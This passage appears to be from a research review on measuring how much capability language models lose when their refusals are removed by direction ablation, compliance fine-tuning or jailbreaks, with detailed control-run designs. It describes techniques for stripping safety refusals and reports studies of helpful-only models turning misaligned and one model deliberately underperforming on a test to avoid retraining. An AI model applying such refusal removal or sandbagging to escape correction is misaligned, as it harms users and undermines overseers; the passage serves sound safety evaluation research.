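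Frank counted refusals rather than correct answers. Anyone using the same controls to measure capability has to consider which abilities each ablated concept supports. Ablating sentiment would hurt performance on a test about film reviews, and ablating formality might change how a model states its final answer and cause the grading program to mis-score it. No single concept is neutral for every benchmark, but an experimenter who ablates a dozen separately can at least see whether the damage from refusal ablation falls within the range they cause.

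### Matching on KL divergence

Two edits of equal size can disturb a model very unequally. The strictest control here matches them on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, taken over prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. For a small steering vector with direction v and length c, Luo and colleagues give the approximation

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

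where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the outputs are to a nudge in each direction. If vᵀFv is 100 times larger for the real direction than for a random one, the random vector must be 10 times longer to have the same KL. Luo and colleagues adjusted every vector until its KL on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. Even then, random directions produced on average 26.5% of the real direction's effect. A before-and-after test would have credited that quarter to the concept as well. (This was one behaviour at one layer of one model.)

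In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied three of these controls more widely, to seven behaviours, including refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 109 steering settings, Raj drew 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 shuffled-label vectors and 20 random vectors with matched KL. The real directions moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 points on average, while each kind of control moved it by less than half a point on average.

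Some controls were harder to beat than others, although the averages make them look equally easy. The real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length controls in 96% of settings, of the KL-matched controls in 84%, and of the shuffled controls in 72.5%. This is probably because of the overlap that Luo and colleagues measured. Some shuffled vectors point roughly along the real direction and others roughly against it, so individual vectors can have large effects that cancel in the average.

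Raj's controls show that the change in behaviour depends on the direction, but not that the loss of ability does, because Raj scored them only on behaviour. In a separate test with 64 GSM8K questions per setting, the real steering vectors lowered accuracy by an average of 10.24 points. The drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings. The controls therefore leave open how much of the average drop a random vector with the same KL would have caused, which could be measured by running GSM8K on the KL-matched vectors.

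To apply the design to refusal ablation, the experimenter would have to remove more random directions until the KL matches, because a projection has no natural length to increase. The results would also be harder to interpret. In Raj's study, KL on unrelated prompts measures side effects and the outcome is the intended effect, whereas an ordinary benchmark score is itself a side effect. If refusal and algebra share some machinery, ablating refusal disturbs algebra and raises the KL on ordinary prompts. The experimenter then strengthens the control until it disturbs ordinary prompts just as much, and subtracting that control removes part of the capability loss that ablating refusal caused.

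The two kinds of control can give very different results. Suppose the original model scores 80, the refusal-ablated model 74, a control matched on weight change 79, and a control matched on KL 75. The removal-specific change is −5 by the first control and −1 by the second. Both results are correct, because refusal ablation lowers the score five points more than other edits that change the weights as much, and one point more than other edits that change the outputs as much. The −5 is the better estimate of what is lost by removing refusals this way, while the −1 shows that most of the loss would come with any equally disruptive edit. A study that runs only one of these controls should state which comparison it makes.

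Edits with similar KL divergence from the original model can also do very different amounts of damage. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports one ablation of Gemma-4-31B that lowered average capability by 21.4 points at a divergence of 0.128. Four other edits in the study, with divergences between 0.085 and 0.151, lowered it by only 0.15 to 0.94 points. This may be because KL is averaged over many tokens, so a rare error that ruins a calculation barely changes it. A single KL-matched control could therefore lose half a point or 21 points, and the estimated removal-specific change would depend heavily on which control was used. This is a strong reason to use many control directions and report the spread of their results.

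### Topic and capability content in the refusal direction

The harmful prompts used to compute the refusal direction tend to be about hacking, weapons and fraud, while the harmless ones are about cooking, travel or school mathematics. The difference between the average activations for the two sets contains whatever distinguishes these subjects as well as whatever makes the model refuse, so ablating it may damage the model's knowledge of the subjects. None of the controls above would reveal this, because none is built to contain the same subject matter. The damage would therefore be attributed to removing refusals, even if a direction that better isolated refusal would have avoided it. Scores would presumably fall most on benchmarks of hazardous subjects, such as WMDP.

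In Frank's experiments, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing questions about Tiananmen Square after ablation of the political direction, but it often answered about something else, such as Pearl Harbor. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event and another 20% gave the wrong date. Some of the edits were strong enough to garble the text, but that doesn't seem to explain the wrong events, because ablating the safety-refusal direction in the same model garbled a similar share of answers and produced no wrong events in 48 answers. The political direction seems to have carried knowledge of the topic along with the tendency to refuse it. The problem depends on the model, since political ablation produced no wrong events in three others.

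In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) tried to cancel out the subject of harmful prompts by comparing them with harmless prompts on the same subject, for example an attack on a network with the defence of one. This failed on Qwen 3.5 2B. With general-purpose harmless prompts, ablation at any of six layers eliminated refusals on all ten test requests. With matched prompts, no setting eliminated more than one refusal.

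Ten requests are enough to distinguish ten refusals from none, so the failure is real for this model. Petrov argues that projecting out the matched difference changed the activations too little to matter, because it was about a tenth as long as the unmatched one. But standard ablation scales the direction to length 1, which discards its original length, so this explanation works only if the software skipped that step. That possibility fits another of Petrov's findings. The matched directions captured nearly as much of the difference between refused and answered prompts as the unmatched ones (60.2% against 68.9%), so they seem to have pointed roughly the right way. Their lack of effect therefore suggests a problem with how strongly the software applied them.

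*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It used pairs of prompts that share a sentence template and differ only in the part that should make the model decline. In Qwen3-4B, steering along directions from these pairs changed refusals more than steering along directions from independently collected prompts, with all directions scaled to length 1. The test prompts came from the same templates as the pairs, which somewhat favored the matched directions. More importantly, the pairs match in wording but not in subject. For example, one prompt asks how to pick a lock and its partner asks how to draft a meal plan. The experiment therefore supports careful matching in general, but does not show whether a direction with the subject removed would work.

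Petrov's harmless prompts about subjects such as hacking and drugs could be more useful as a control than as a fix. Subtracting the mean activation for general harmless prompts from the mean for these prompts gives a direction that represents the subjects but little of the refusal. If ablating this direction lowers a benchmark score as much as ablating the refusal direction does, both drops probably come from removing subject matter.

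Another approach is to compute the refusal direction first, then remove its overlap with abilities worth protecting. Frank used sample prompts to compute directions for these abilities, including mathematics, coding, reasoning and writing. Frank then used ridge regression, which discourages extreme coefficients, to find the combination of these directions that best reproduced the original refusal direction, and subtracted that combination from it. The overlap fell from about 7% to about 0%. In DeepSeek-R1, the only model for which Frank logged both versions at every layer, the original and cleaned directions gave identical refusal rates.

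An overlap of 7% leaves little to clean up, but Frank studied political refusals. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) examined the standard safety-refusal direction and found much more overlap. Ablating that direction suppressed directions for coding, logic and mathematics nearly as strongly as those related to refusal, and cleaning it by regression avoided suppressing them. These are geometric measurements, and a direction can overlap with one for mathematics without its removal making the model score worse in mathematics. The overlap therefore makes a capability loss plausible but doesn't show that there is one.

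Testing the raw and cleaned edits on the same benchmark would show whether the raw edit does avoidable damage. If the raw edit lowers the score by three points and the cleaned edit lowers it by one, then two points of the loss came from content that the ablation didn't need to remove. The comparison is fair only if both edits remove refusals equally well. A model may use some of its general reasoning to decide whether a request is harmful. If so, regression would take part of what refusing depends on out of the edit, and the cleaned edit would lower the score less partly because it left more refusals in place.

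## Control runs for compliance tuning

A control for compliance tuning needs a second dataset, unrelated to refusing, just as a control for refusal ablation needs a second direction. But two datasets nearly always differ in more than one way. Compliance data typically pairs requests for help with crimes with long, confident answers written by a different model. If the control data consists of short answers to trivia questions, the datasets also differ in subject, length, style and authorship. Any of these differences could change a benchmark score more than losing refusals does.

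### What a control run has to match

Building the control data to match the compliance data avoids most of these differences. Suppose an experimenter has 4,000 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer from a helper model. For the control, they ask the same model to answer a large set of harmless requests, with the same instructions about tone and format, and keep 4,000 answers whose lengths match those in the compliance data. Any other material in the compliance run, such as mathematics problems to protect general ability, also goes into the control. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates), the same settings and the same number of steps.

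A mismatch in any of these can look like an effect of removing refusals:

| Mismatch | What it would imitate |
|---|---|
| The control starts from a different version of the model | A cost or a gain, depending on which version was better to begin with |
| The control has fewer examples or steps, or gentler settings | A cost, because the control suffers less generic damage |
| Compliance answers are shorter and show less working | Lost reasoning ability, because the tuned model learns to answer briefly |
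| Another model wrote the compliance answers, and the original wrote the control answers | A cost, because only the compliance run contains unfamiliar wording |
| Compliance answers are enthusiastic and control answers are neutral | A change of character caused by complying |
| Compliance answers teach chemistry or hacking, and control answers teach cooking | Hidden knowledge that removing refusals has unlocked |
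| Only the compliance run includes practice on ordinary tasks | A gain, or no cost where there is one |

Authorship is the hardest of these to match. The original model can write the control answers but refuses to write the compliance answers, so one helper model should write both. Even then, the helper's harmful answers may be further from the original model's normal style than the helper's harmless answers are. The experimenter can check this by measuring the probability the original model assigns to each successive word in the two datasets. Some difference is unavoidable at the start of an answer, where the original model assigns high probability to a refusal, and compliance tuning is meant to remove that difference. If the compliance answers are also much less probable than the control answers further on, the wording is badly matched.

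Reinforcement learning has no fixed answers to match, because the model writes its own. The control needs the same number of updates, but with a reward for something else, such as clear answers to harmless questions. That reward also has to vary between answers about as much as the compliance reward does, because if the model already gets the maximum reward every time, its weights will barely change.

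OpenAI used a contrast of this kind to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow type of bad answer makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Fine-tuning a model to answer incorrectly in one narrow subject caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning it to answer correctly did not, so fine-tuning alone can't be the explanation. Compliance tuning has no equally clean opposite. An experimenter could pair the same harmful requests with refusals, which would match the subject perfectly, but refusals tend to be short and repetitive, and training on them can do a lot of damage of its own.

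### How much the wording of the answers matters

The best evidence on that damage comes from researchers who did the reverse and added safety to reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, as described earlier, training on direct refusals reduced reasoning ability far more than training on long safety reasoning. It also improved safety more, cutting the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, compared with 30.8% after training on long reasoning. So far, this is consistent with a simple tradeoff between safety and reasoning ability.

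Two other models in *Safety Tax* don't fit that account. After training on the long-reasoning data, LIMO32B fell from 49.49% to 41.41% on GPQA, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The GPQA drop amounts to 16 questions, so chance may explain some of it. After the same training, a version of Qwen-32B that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost only 1.01 points and became somewhat safer. *Safety Tax* suggests that this model lost less because the safety data also came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and so resembled what it would have written. The study had no run on harmless data, which would have shown how much of LIMO32B's drop was related to safety.

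The rewording experiment in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tested the idea directly. A second dataset in that paper gives a cleaner comparison than the direct refusals described earlier, because the model's average safety score was 98.4% with either wording. The model's reasoning score was 57.8 before training, 21.1 after training on the original wording, and 42.3 after training on its own wording. More than half of the loss from the original training therefore came from the wording of the answers rather than the safety they taught.

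With a third dataset, however, rewording recovered only 3.4 points of a 17-point loss. It is also unclear whether familiarity explains the recovery. The direct-refusal data has the same short passage of reasoning before every refusal, and a model that rewords it will probably produce more varied text, perhaps of a different length. Either difference could account for some of the recovery. A control run should match the compliance data on familiarity, variety and length, so which of them helped hardly matters when designing one.

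The same paper gives a reason to match the amount of training closely. Just ten direct-refusal examples raised the average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and 1,000 examples raised it to 99.5%. Meanwhile, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% after 100 examples to 16.4% after 600. The change in behaviour came early and much of the damage came later, when there was little safety left to gain. If compliance tuning works the same way, a control run that stops early will miss most of the generic damage. (Individual runs also vary: the paper apparently reports 16.4% for 600 unreworded examples in one experiment and 29.0% in another.)

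### A compliance study with a size-matched control

A June 2026 study of helpful-only models, from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, included a control run for compliance tuning. The researchers began with five existing models: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B; and an ablated Qwen3.5 model. Jinx was often badly misaligned, suggesting crimes to users and expressing a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions, and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. Most of the models endorsed users' delusions, and most kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt instructed them to refuse.

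The researchers didn't know how the developers had trained most of these models, so they couldn't tell what caused the problems. They therefore removed refusals themselves from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Their "anti-refusal" pipeline was supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on compliance with harmful requests, with mathematics problems mixed in to maintain general ability. Many of the same side effects appeared. The models flattered users, were hard to steer with system prompts, and showed some misalignment, which generally grew during training. When asked about a harmful answer afterwards, they very often expressed regret, which suggests that the training changed their behavior more than how they described their values.

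For the control, the researchers repeated the supervised stage using the same amount of benign data in place of the compliance data. The resulting models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. This is good evidence that supervised training of that size doesn't produce the side effects by itself. It is weaker evidence about the reinforcement learning stage, which had no control, and matching the datasets on size doesn't rule out effects of tone, authorship or subject.

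The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on three models' answers to the same harmful requests, keeping only answers that a judge rated harmful. Some of the three models were helpful-only and some were jailbroken. The amount of misalignment depended on which model had written the answers. The researchers describe these experiments as cursory and don't draw conclusions about the cause. In a separate week of informal experiments, another researcher found that plain, neutral answers to harmful requests caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. A size-matched benign control would not have revealed either effect, because both are differences between sets of compliance answers.

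The same training data can also have different side effects depending on the starting model. When the researchers applied anti-refusal training to pretrained models with no safety training, the resulting models were often more misaligned than those that started from a safety-trained model.

The researchers also tried to remove the side effects while keeping the compliance. They wrote a document describing the character of a coherent helpful-only model, then trained on conversations about it alongside the harmful requests and mathematics. A second version added supervised training on synthetic documents based on the same description. Both versions still complied with nearly all harmful requests and endorsed delusions, but they were less misaligned, expressed less regret and followed system prompts better. The version with synthetic documents also did badly on purpose more often in an arithmetic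 test where good results would lead to retraining.

These models comply as readily as the simpler ones, so most of the side effects can't be an inevitable result of removing refusals. However, the character description may not be what helped. The extra conversations also made harmful answers a smaller share of the training data, and an equal number of conversations about something else might also have diluted their influence. A third run using such conversations instead would settle the question.

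These findings are all about behaviour, not capability. Even the arithmetic test checked whether a model would deliberately underperform. But the design would work for capability with few changes. The experimenter would give the anti-refusal model and the benign control the same mathematics, science and coding tests, and add a control for the reinforcement learning stage.

### Scores can also rise for generic reasons

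So far the generic change has mostly been a loss, but it can also be a gain, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A "red team" trained some models to sandbag, meaning to hide their true ability on a test, and a "blue team" tried to identify those models. Among other methods, the blue team used anti-refusal training, because earlier work had found that it could restore hidden abilities.

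The blue team trained each model on about 4,000 compliant answers to harmful requests. Refusals fell rapidly to near zero, but scores on most tasks also declined significantly during training. To limit the decline, the team tried mixing in randomly selected ordinary transcripts from the unaltered model. Their reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, improved by 9% with that mixture. Because this model wasn't sandbagging, an improvement was no longer evidence of sandbagging, and the team abandoned the approach.

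The ordinary transcripts are the likelier cause of the 9% improvement, but someone who only compared the model before and after training could easily attribute it to the removal of refusals. If such transcripts raise a score by nine points and removing refusals lowers it by five, the score still rises by four, and only a control run that includes the transcripts would reveal the loss. The effect also depends on which transcripts are used. When Taylor and colleagues later mixed in the model's replies to real users' opening messages, the results were about the same as without any added data.

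Training unrelated to refusals can raise capability scores, even when it uses only one example. In another part of the audit, the blue team trained the reference model repeatedly on a single worked solution by a stronger model. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 71% on a set of reasoning problems, from 39% to 47% on a coding test and from 30% to 36% on GPQA. Training on a single coding solution raised the reasoning score by 9.8 points, about as much as training on a solution from the reasoning test. The team kept the best of several saved versions each time, which exaggerates the gains somewhat.

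These gains were also erratic. One red-team decoy was a copy of the same reference model with 300 extra layers that did nothing, so the two models were equivalent before training. After training on one solution, the copy gained nine points on GPQA and nothing on the coding test. The two models were trained at different learning rates and possibly on different solutions, but an experimenter still can't subtract a typical generic gain found in one study from another study's results.

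Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) called the general problem "training on the test task". A model may score higher because its training included more practice at a certain kind of question, even if it never saw the test questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes their remedy, which is to give every model the same practice before testing. Here, the original model, the compliance-tuned model and the control would all first train briefly on the same sample questions. Later work found that such practice makes comparisons between models more consistent.

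This remedy has weaknesses. Practising on different reasoning datasets can give the same model substantially different scores, and some benchmarks have no suitable practice questions. MMLU's training set, for instance, focuses on reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge. Practice could also repair a real loss before anyone measures it. Reporting scores with and without practice is therefore sensible. If the compliance-tuned model trails the control before practice but not after, it had probably lost familiarity with the test format rather than the underlying ability.

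The same reasoning applies to "repaired" models. After refusal ablation lowers a model's scores, its maker may fine-tune it on ordinary data to raise them again. Suppose the original scores 80, the ablated model 74 and the repaired model 79. If the same fine-tuning would have raised the original to 84, the repaired model is still five points behind where it would have been with its refusals intact, even though it is only one point below the original's score of 80. Four of the five points it gained are a general benefit of the fine-tuning, which the original would also have received, and one is a repair of the ablation damage.

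Ordinary data may also affect an altered model differently from an original one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, used inside OpenAI for evaluations, that sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted. Fine-tuning it on benign data written by humans made this behaviour worse. Fine-tuning meant to repair an altered model could therefore restore its benchmark scores while worsening a side effect, and the same fine-tuning on the original model would not reveal the problem. The experimenter has to test the altered model for side effects before and after the repair.

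### When the control run weakens refusals

It is hard to predict when a control run will itself weaken refusals. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers, after checking by hand that none touched on safety. They tested each model on 440 harmful requests before and after training. Gemma-3-1B's compliance rate rose from 30.2% to 65.5%, while Llama-3.2-1B's rose only from 34.5% to 38.4% and Gemma-3-4B's hardly changed. Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 83.2% to 69.8%, perhaps because its general quality had declined. These figures are averages over three random seeds, so they are unlikely to be flukes of a single run.

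Gentler training on that dataset, which most experimenters would have accepted as a control, helped, but Gemma-3-1B's compliance still rose to 44.1%. The language of the training data also mattered. When Hawkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on a Hindi translation of the same examples, it complied with 76.8% of the English requests.

Part of the explanation may be which prompts the original model would have refused. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained three models on ordinary harmless instructions and then scored their replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The averages stayed between 1.00 and 1.13. They then trained the models on harmless prompts that the models were inclined to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers, and the averages rose to between 2.08 and 2.82. Training on openly harmful answers gave averages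 of 4.59 to 4.74. The second dataset, though harmless, taught the models to answer where they would have refused, and this carried over to harmful requests.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues kept the answers and the amount of training fixed and varied only how readily the model refused the prompts. As the share of prompts it refused before training rose from 6% to 88%, its harmfulness score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03. An experimenter can therefore reduce this effect by first giving every control prompt to the original model and discarding those it refuses.

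This screening makes it harder to match the control's subject to that of the compliance data. The closest harmless match for compliance data about hacking is a set of computer security questions, which a cautious model is most likely to refuse. Screening is also incomplete. *Safety Offset Learning* includes a training run on 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful data in other respects. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused only 2% of them, yet its harmfulness score rose from about 1.0 to 1.59 after the run. Even a carefully chosen control therefore needs a refusal test after training.

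If refusals also fell in the control, A − C understates the capability lost by removing them and needs correcting. In the earlier example, the original model scored 80, the compliance-tuned model 74 and the control 76. If the original refuses 90% of harmful test requests, the compliance-tuned model 2% and the control 60%, then compliance tuning lowered the refusal rate by 88 percentage points and the control run lowered it by 30.

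One way to correct for this is to assume that the cost is proportional to the refusal removed. Let g be the generic change and k the change in score for each percentage point of refusal removed. Then

compliance-tuned model: g + 88k = −6

control: g + 30k = −4

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 58k = −2, so k is about −0.034. The removal-specific change is 88k, or about −3 points, and the generic change is also about −3. Without the correction, the estimates would have been −2 for the removal-specific change and −4 for the generic change. In general, the correction multiplies A − C by a/(a − c), where a is the refusal removed by compliance tuning and c is the refusal removed by the control run.

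The assumption of proportionality is fragile. The first refusals to disappear may be borderline cases that take very little change to the weights, in which case the control has incurred almost none of the cost. Alternatively, the first small disturbance may damage something that refusing and reasoning both depend on, and the control has then incurred most of it. The answer changes a great deal with the share:

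| Share of the removal cost already present in the control | Removal-specific change | Generic change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −4 |
| 34% (proportional) | −3 | −3 |
| 50% | −4 | −2 |
| 67% | −6 | 0 |

The scores and refusal rates are identical in every row. Measuring refusal on a different scale doesn't help much either. If the capability loss is proportional to the change in the log-odds of refusing, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, the estimate is −2.8, which is close to −3 but depends on the same kind of assumption.

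The limited evidence does not favour proportionality. In the *Safety Tax* experiment, training on direct refusals lowered the reasoning score by about 0.52 points for each percentage point by which it reduced harmful answers, while training on long safety reasoning lowered it by about 0.24, so the rate differed by a factor of two within one model. Hawkins and colleagues compared changes in compliance with changes on a shortened version of MMLU and found no consistent relationship. The two rose together in Gemma-3-1B, but in Llama-3.2-1B compliance rose as the MMLU score fell. This isn't a direct test, because each change in score combines generic fine-tuning effects with any capability loss from removing refusals. But it suggests that k is either small or different for every model, and that an experimenter can't use a value measured elsewhere.

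The correction also magnifies noise. In the example, it multiplies the estimate by 88/58, or about 1.5, so an estimate of −2 with a margin of error of two points becomes −3 with a margin of three. If the control's refusal rate had fallen to 20%, the multiplier would be almost five and the margin about ten points, making the corrected figure useless. The experimenter would then need a different control.

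Adding a few refusals to the control data could restore most of the model's refusals, but it could also make the model refuse harmless prompts. Ten examples had both effects in the work on rewording. The model refused none of the harmless prompts in a test of over-caution before training, and between 48% and 70% afterwards, depending on the dataset. A control with that problem might refuse ordinary benchmark questions, and its lower score would make removing refusals look less damaging to capability than it is.

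It is safer to run several controls on different harmless datasets and compare those that weakened refusal with those that did not. Under the proportional correction, a control in the example that still refuses 90% of harmful requests should score about 77. If it scores 76 instead, losing the first 30 points of refusal did not lower the score, and the removal-specific change is −2 after all.

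## Measuring ability on questions the original model refuses

The comparisons so far assume that the original model answers the test questions. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly, but many grading programs mark it as an error, which makes removing refusals look like a gain in ability.

Suppose a biology test has 100 questions. The original model refuses 20 of them and gets 60 of the other 80 right. If it had tried those 20, it would have got 12 right. Removing refusals does some damage, so the altered model gets 56 of the 80 right and 10 of the 20.

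| | 80 questions the original answers | 20 questions the original refuses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as marked | 60 right | 0 right | 60% |
| Original, if it had answered everything | 60 right | 12 right | 72% |
| Altered model | 56 right | 10 right | 66% |

The marked score rose by six points, although the model's ability fell by six. A control doesn't correct this error, because a good control keeps its refusals. If the control gets 58 of the 80 right and refuses the other 20, it scores 58%, and the measured removal-specific change is +8 points.

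In a real study the experimenter would not know the 72% figure. The original model might have got anywhere from none to all of the 20 questions it refused right, so its ability lies between 60% and 80%, and the true change lies between +6 and −14 points. The experimenter can report that range, or drop the 20 questions and compare the models on the other 80. On those 80, the original scores 75%, the control 72.5% and the altered model 70%. This comparison is sound, but it leaves out the questions that matter most to someone testing for dangerous abilities.

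Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. The released model had scored 0.0 on the written test, but the trained model outscored human experts. They attribute the gains on their biology tests partly to greater ability and partly to the model no longer refusing. Their anti-refusal version provides a baseline for measuring the effect of the extra biology training, but there is no such baseline for measuring the effect of removing refusals.

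Scoring refusals as errors is reasonable when the question is whether a model gets a job done. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard for biological data analysis, gives a refused task zero. But some refusals come from the provider's filter rather than the model. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on routine biology tasks and found refusal rates from 7% to 74%, most often because the filter blocked the request before the model started reasoning. If someone compares an original model behind such a filter with an altered copy on their own computer, the measured effect of the alteration will include the effect of removing the filter.

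### Teaching a model to refuse harmless questions

Nikolić and colleagues obtain the missing baseline by creating the refusals themselves. They take a model that answers mathematics or biology questions and measure its accuracy, which serves as the baseline. Then they train the model to refuse the subject, undo the refusal, and test it on the subject again.

They used 1,000 GSM8K problems and 1,000 biology questions from WMDP. Llama 3.1 8B initially scored 82.1% on the mathematics and 69.5% on the biology, and the 70B version scored 93.9% and 79.2%. To teach refusal, they fine-tuned each model on 8,790 mathematics prompts or 9,998 biology prompts, paired with refusals in varied wording. Both models then refused about 95% of the mathematics problems. In a milder version, they left the weights unchanged and used the system prompt to tell the model to refuse the subject.

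In their notation, the jailbreak tax introduced earlier is

(BaseUtil − JailUtil) ÷ BaseUtil,

where BaseUtil is that baseline and JailUtil is the later accuracy on the questions the model answers.

Leaving out the unanswered questions separates the model's accuracy from how often it answers. Suppose the baseline accuracy is 80%, and after an incomplete removal the model answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right. Counting the remaining refusals as errors would give 40% accuracy and a tax of 50%. JailUtil is 80%, so the tax is zero, which is right if the answered half is typical of the whole test.

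### When the answered questions are not typical

The questions the model answers may well be easier than the ones it refuses. Suppose the baseline accuracy of 80% comes from 57 correct answers on 60 easy questions and 23 on 40 hard ones. After the removal, the model answers only the easy questions and gets 54 right. JailUtil is then 90% and the tax is −12.5%, which looks like a gain even though the model's score on the easy questions fell from 57 to 54.

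*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It compares a model trained to answer nearly every problem with versions trained to abstain when they might be wrong. The first model was right on 88.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, but on only 33.6% of the 154 that one cautious version skipped. The most cautious version skipped about a third of the set. The first model was right on 75.2% of those problems, so it must have been right on about 95% of the rest. Dropping the skipped problems would raise its score by more than six points without any change in ability.

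*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes the effect mathematically. Every question has a refusal score and a wrongness score, both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The model refuses if the refusal score passes a threshold, and would answer wrongly if the wrongness score passes another. For a model that refuses half the questions and could get half of all the questions right, this implies that its accuracy on the questions it answers is

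½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π.

That is 67% if ρ is 0.5, 50% if ρ is zero, and 33% if ρ is −0.5. The model's ability is the same in all three cases.

Removing refusals can also bias the answered-only score downward, because models refuse some questions for lack of knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, computed a direction for each kind of refusal in six models, using prompts matched for topic and format. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. An edit aimed at safety refusals may therefore also suppress refusals based on lack of knowledge. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, ablating the safety direction left some of the other refusals in place, but using a direction computed from all 11 of their prompt types suppressed refusals broadly.

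Suppose the original model answers 80 questions, gets 60 right, and declines another 20 that it knows almost nothing about. The altered model gets the same 60 right, attempts the other 20, and gets two of them right. Its accuracy on answered questions is 62%, compared with 75% for the original, even though it has lost no ability.

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients die during a trial. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* gives the example of a trial that measures knee pain a year after surgery. If surgery affects who survives, the survivors in the two groups are no longer comparable. One remedy is principal stratification, which compares only patients who would survive under either treatment. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* applies it to such trials. Researchers can't identify those patients, because each patient receives only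 one treatment. With language models, an experimenter can ask every model every question and keep only the questions that all the models answer.

This is especially easy in the taught-refusal design, because the model answered everything before it learned to refuse. In the example with easy and hard questions, the model's baseline on the 60 answered questions is 57 correct, or 95%, so the fall to 90% is clear. The experimenter should also report how many questions went unanswered. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for harmful requests by pairing a score for the content of compliant answers with the share of requests that got no compliant answer.

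The measured loss also depends on what counts as an answer. Nikolić and colleagues counted a reply as an answer only if it followed a prescribed format. If undoing the refusal damages a model so much that it omits the final answer, the reply is excluded from JailUtil instead of being counted as an error, and the loss looks smaller than it is.

### Checks on the design

Teaching a model to refuse could itself make it less capable. Nikolić and colleagues checked for this by testing Llama 3.1 8B on subjects it had not learned to refuse. It scored 83.6% on 1,425 MMLU questions in the social sciences and humanities before fine-tuning, and 84.6% after learning to refuse mathematics. On the easiest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 88.5% before fine-tuning and 87.0% after learning to refuse biology. They conclude that neither difference is significant.

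This check could easily miss a real loss of two or three points. The system-prompt version, whose weights were unchanged, scored 91.2% on the same MATH problems when prompted to refuse biology, 2.8 points above the original. The check also leaves out the refused subject, where refusal training is most likely to cause damage.

Nikolić and colleagues' counter-tuning, which retrained the models on ordinary questions and answers, largely preserved their original accuracy. Models can apparently learn to refuse, and then unlearn it, without losing much accuracy. But the retraining also gave the models practice in the subject being tested, which may have hidden a loss of ability.

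The repaired models described earlier lacked a control from before the damage. Similarly, the missing control here is the model from before it learned to refuse, tuned on the same questions and answers. An ordinary control run starting from the refusing model wouldn't help, because that model would still refuse the questions.

Even with this control, the measured loss combines the damage from teaching the refusal with the damage from undoing it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An experimenter could adapt this design to separate the two kinds of damage by training a model to refuse mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. Testing the model with the password before removing the refusal would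 measure its ability after the refusal training alone.

Greenblatt and colleagues also found that the quality of the answers used for retraining can limit how much ability comes back. Good answers restored nearly all of the hidden ability on most tasks, and for long answers a single example was often enough to restore most of it. Answers from a weak model restored less, no matter how many were used. Counter-tuning on poor answers would therefore make it look as if removing refusals had damaged the model's ability.

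These results concern changes to the weights. Jailbreak prompts can also reduce capability. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Anthropic researchers reported that the average loss from these prompts was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. Nikolić and colleagues, however, had found in 2025 that more capable models did not lose less capability.

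Nikolić and colleagues also built a test that uses a model's own safety refusals. They had GPT-4o reword GSM8K problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking while keeping the numbers and logic. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems. Because the odd wording might make the problems harder, or GPT-4o might have broken some, the researchers also made a harmless version of each, about unicorns or magic potions. They kept a harmful problem only if the model solved the harmless version.

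Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.1% on GSM8K but only 52.0% on the harmless rewordings. Without these rewordings as a control, researchers would have attributed most of that gap to removing refusals.

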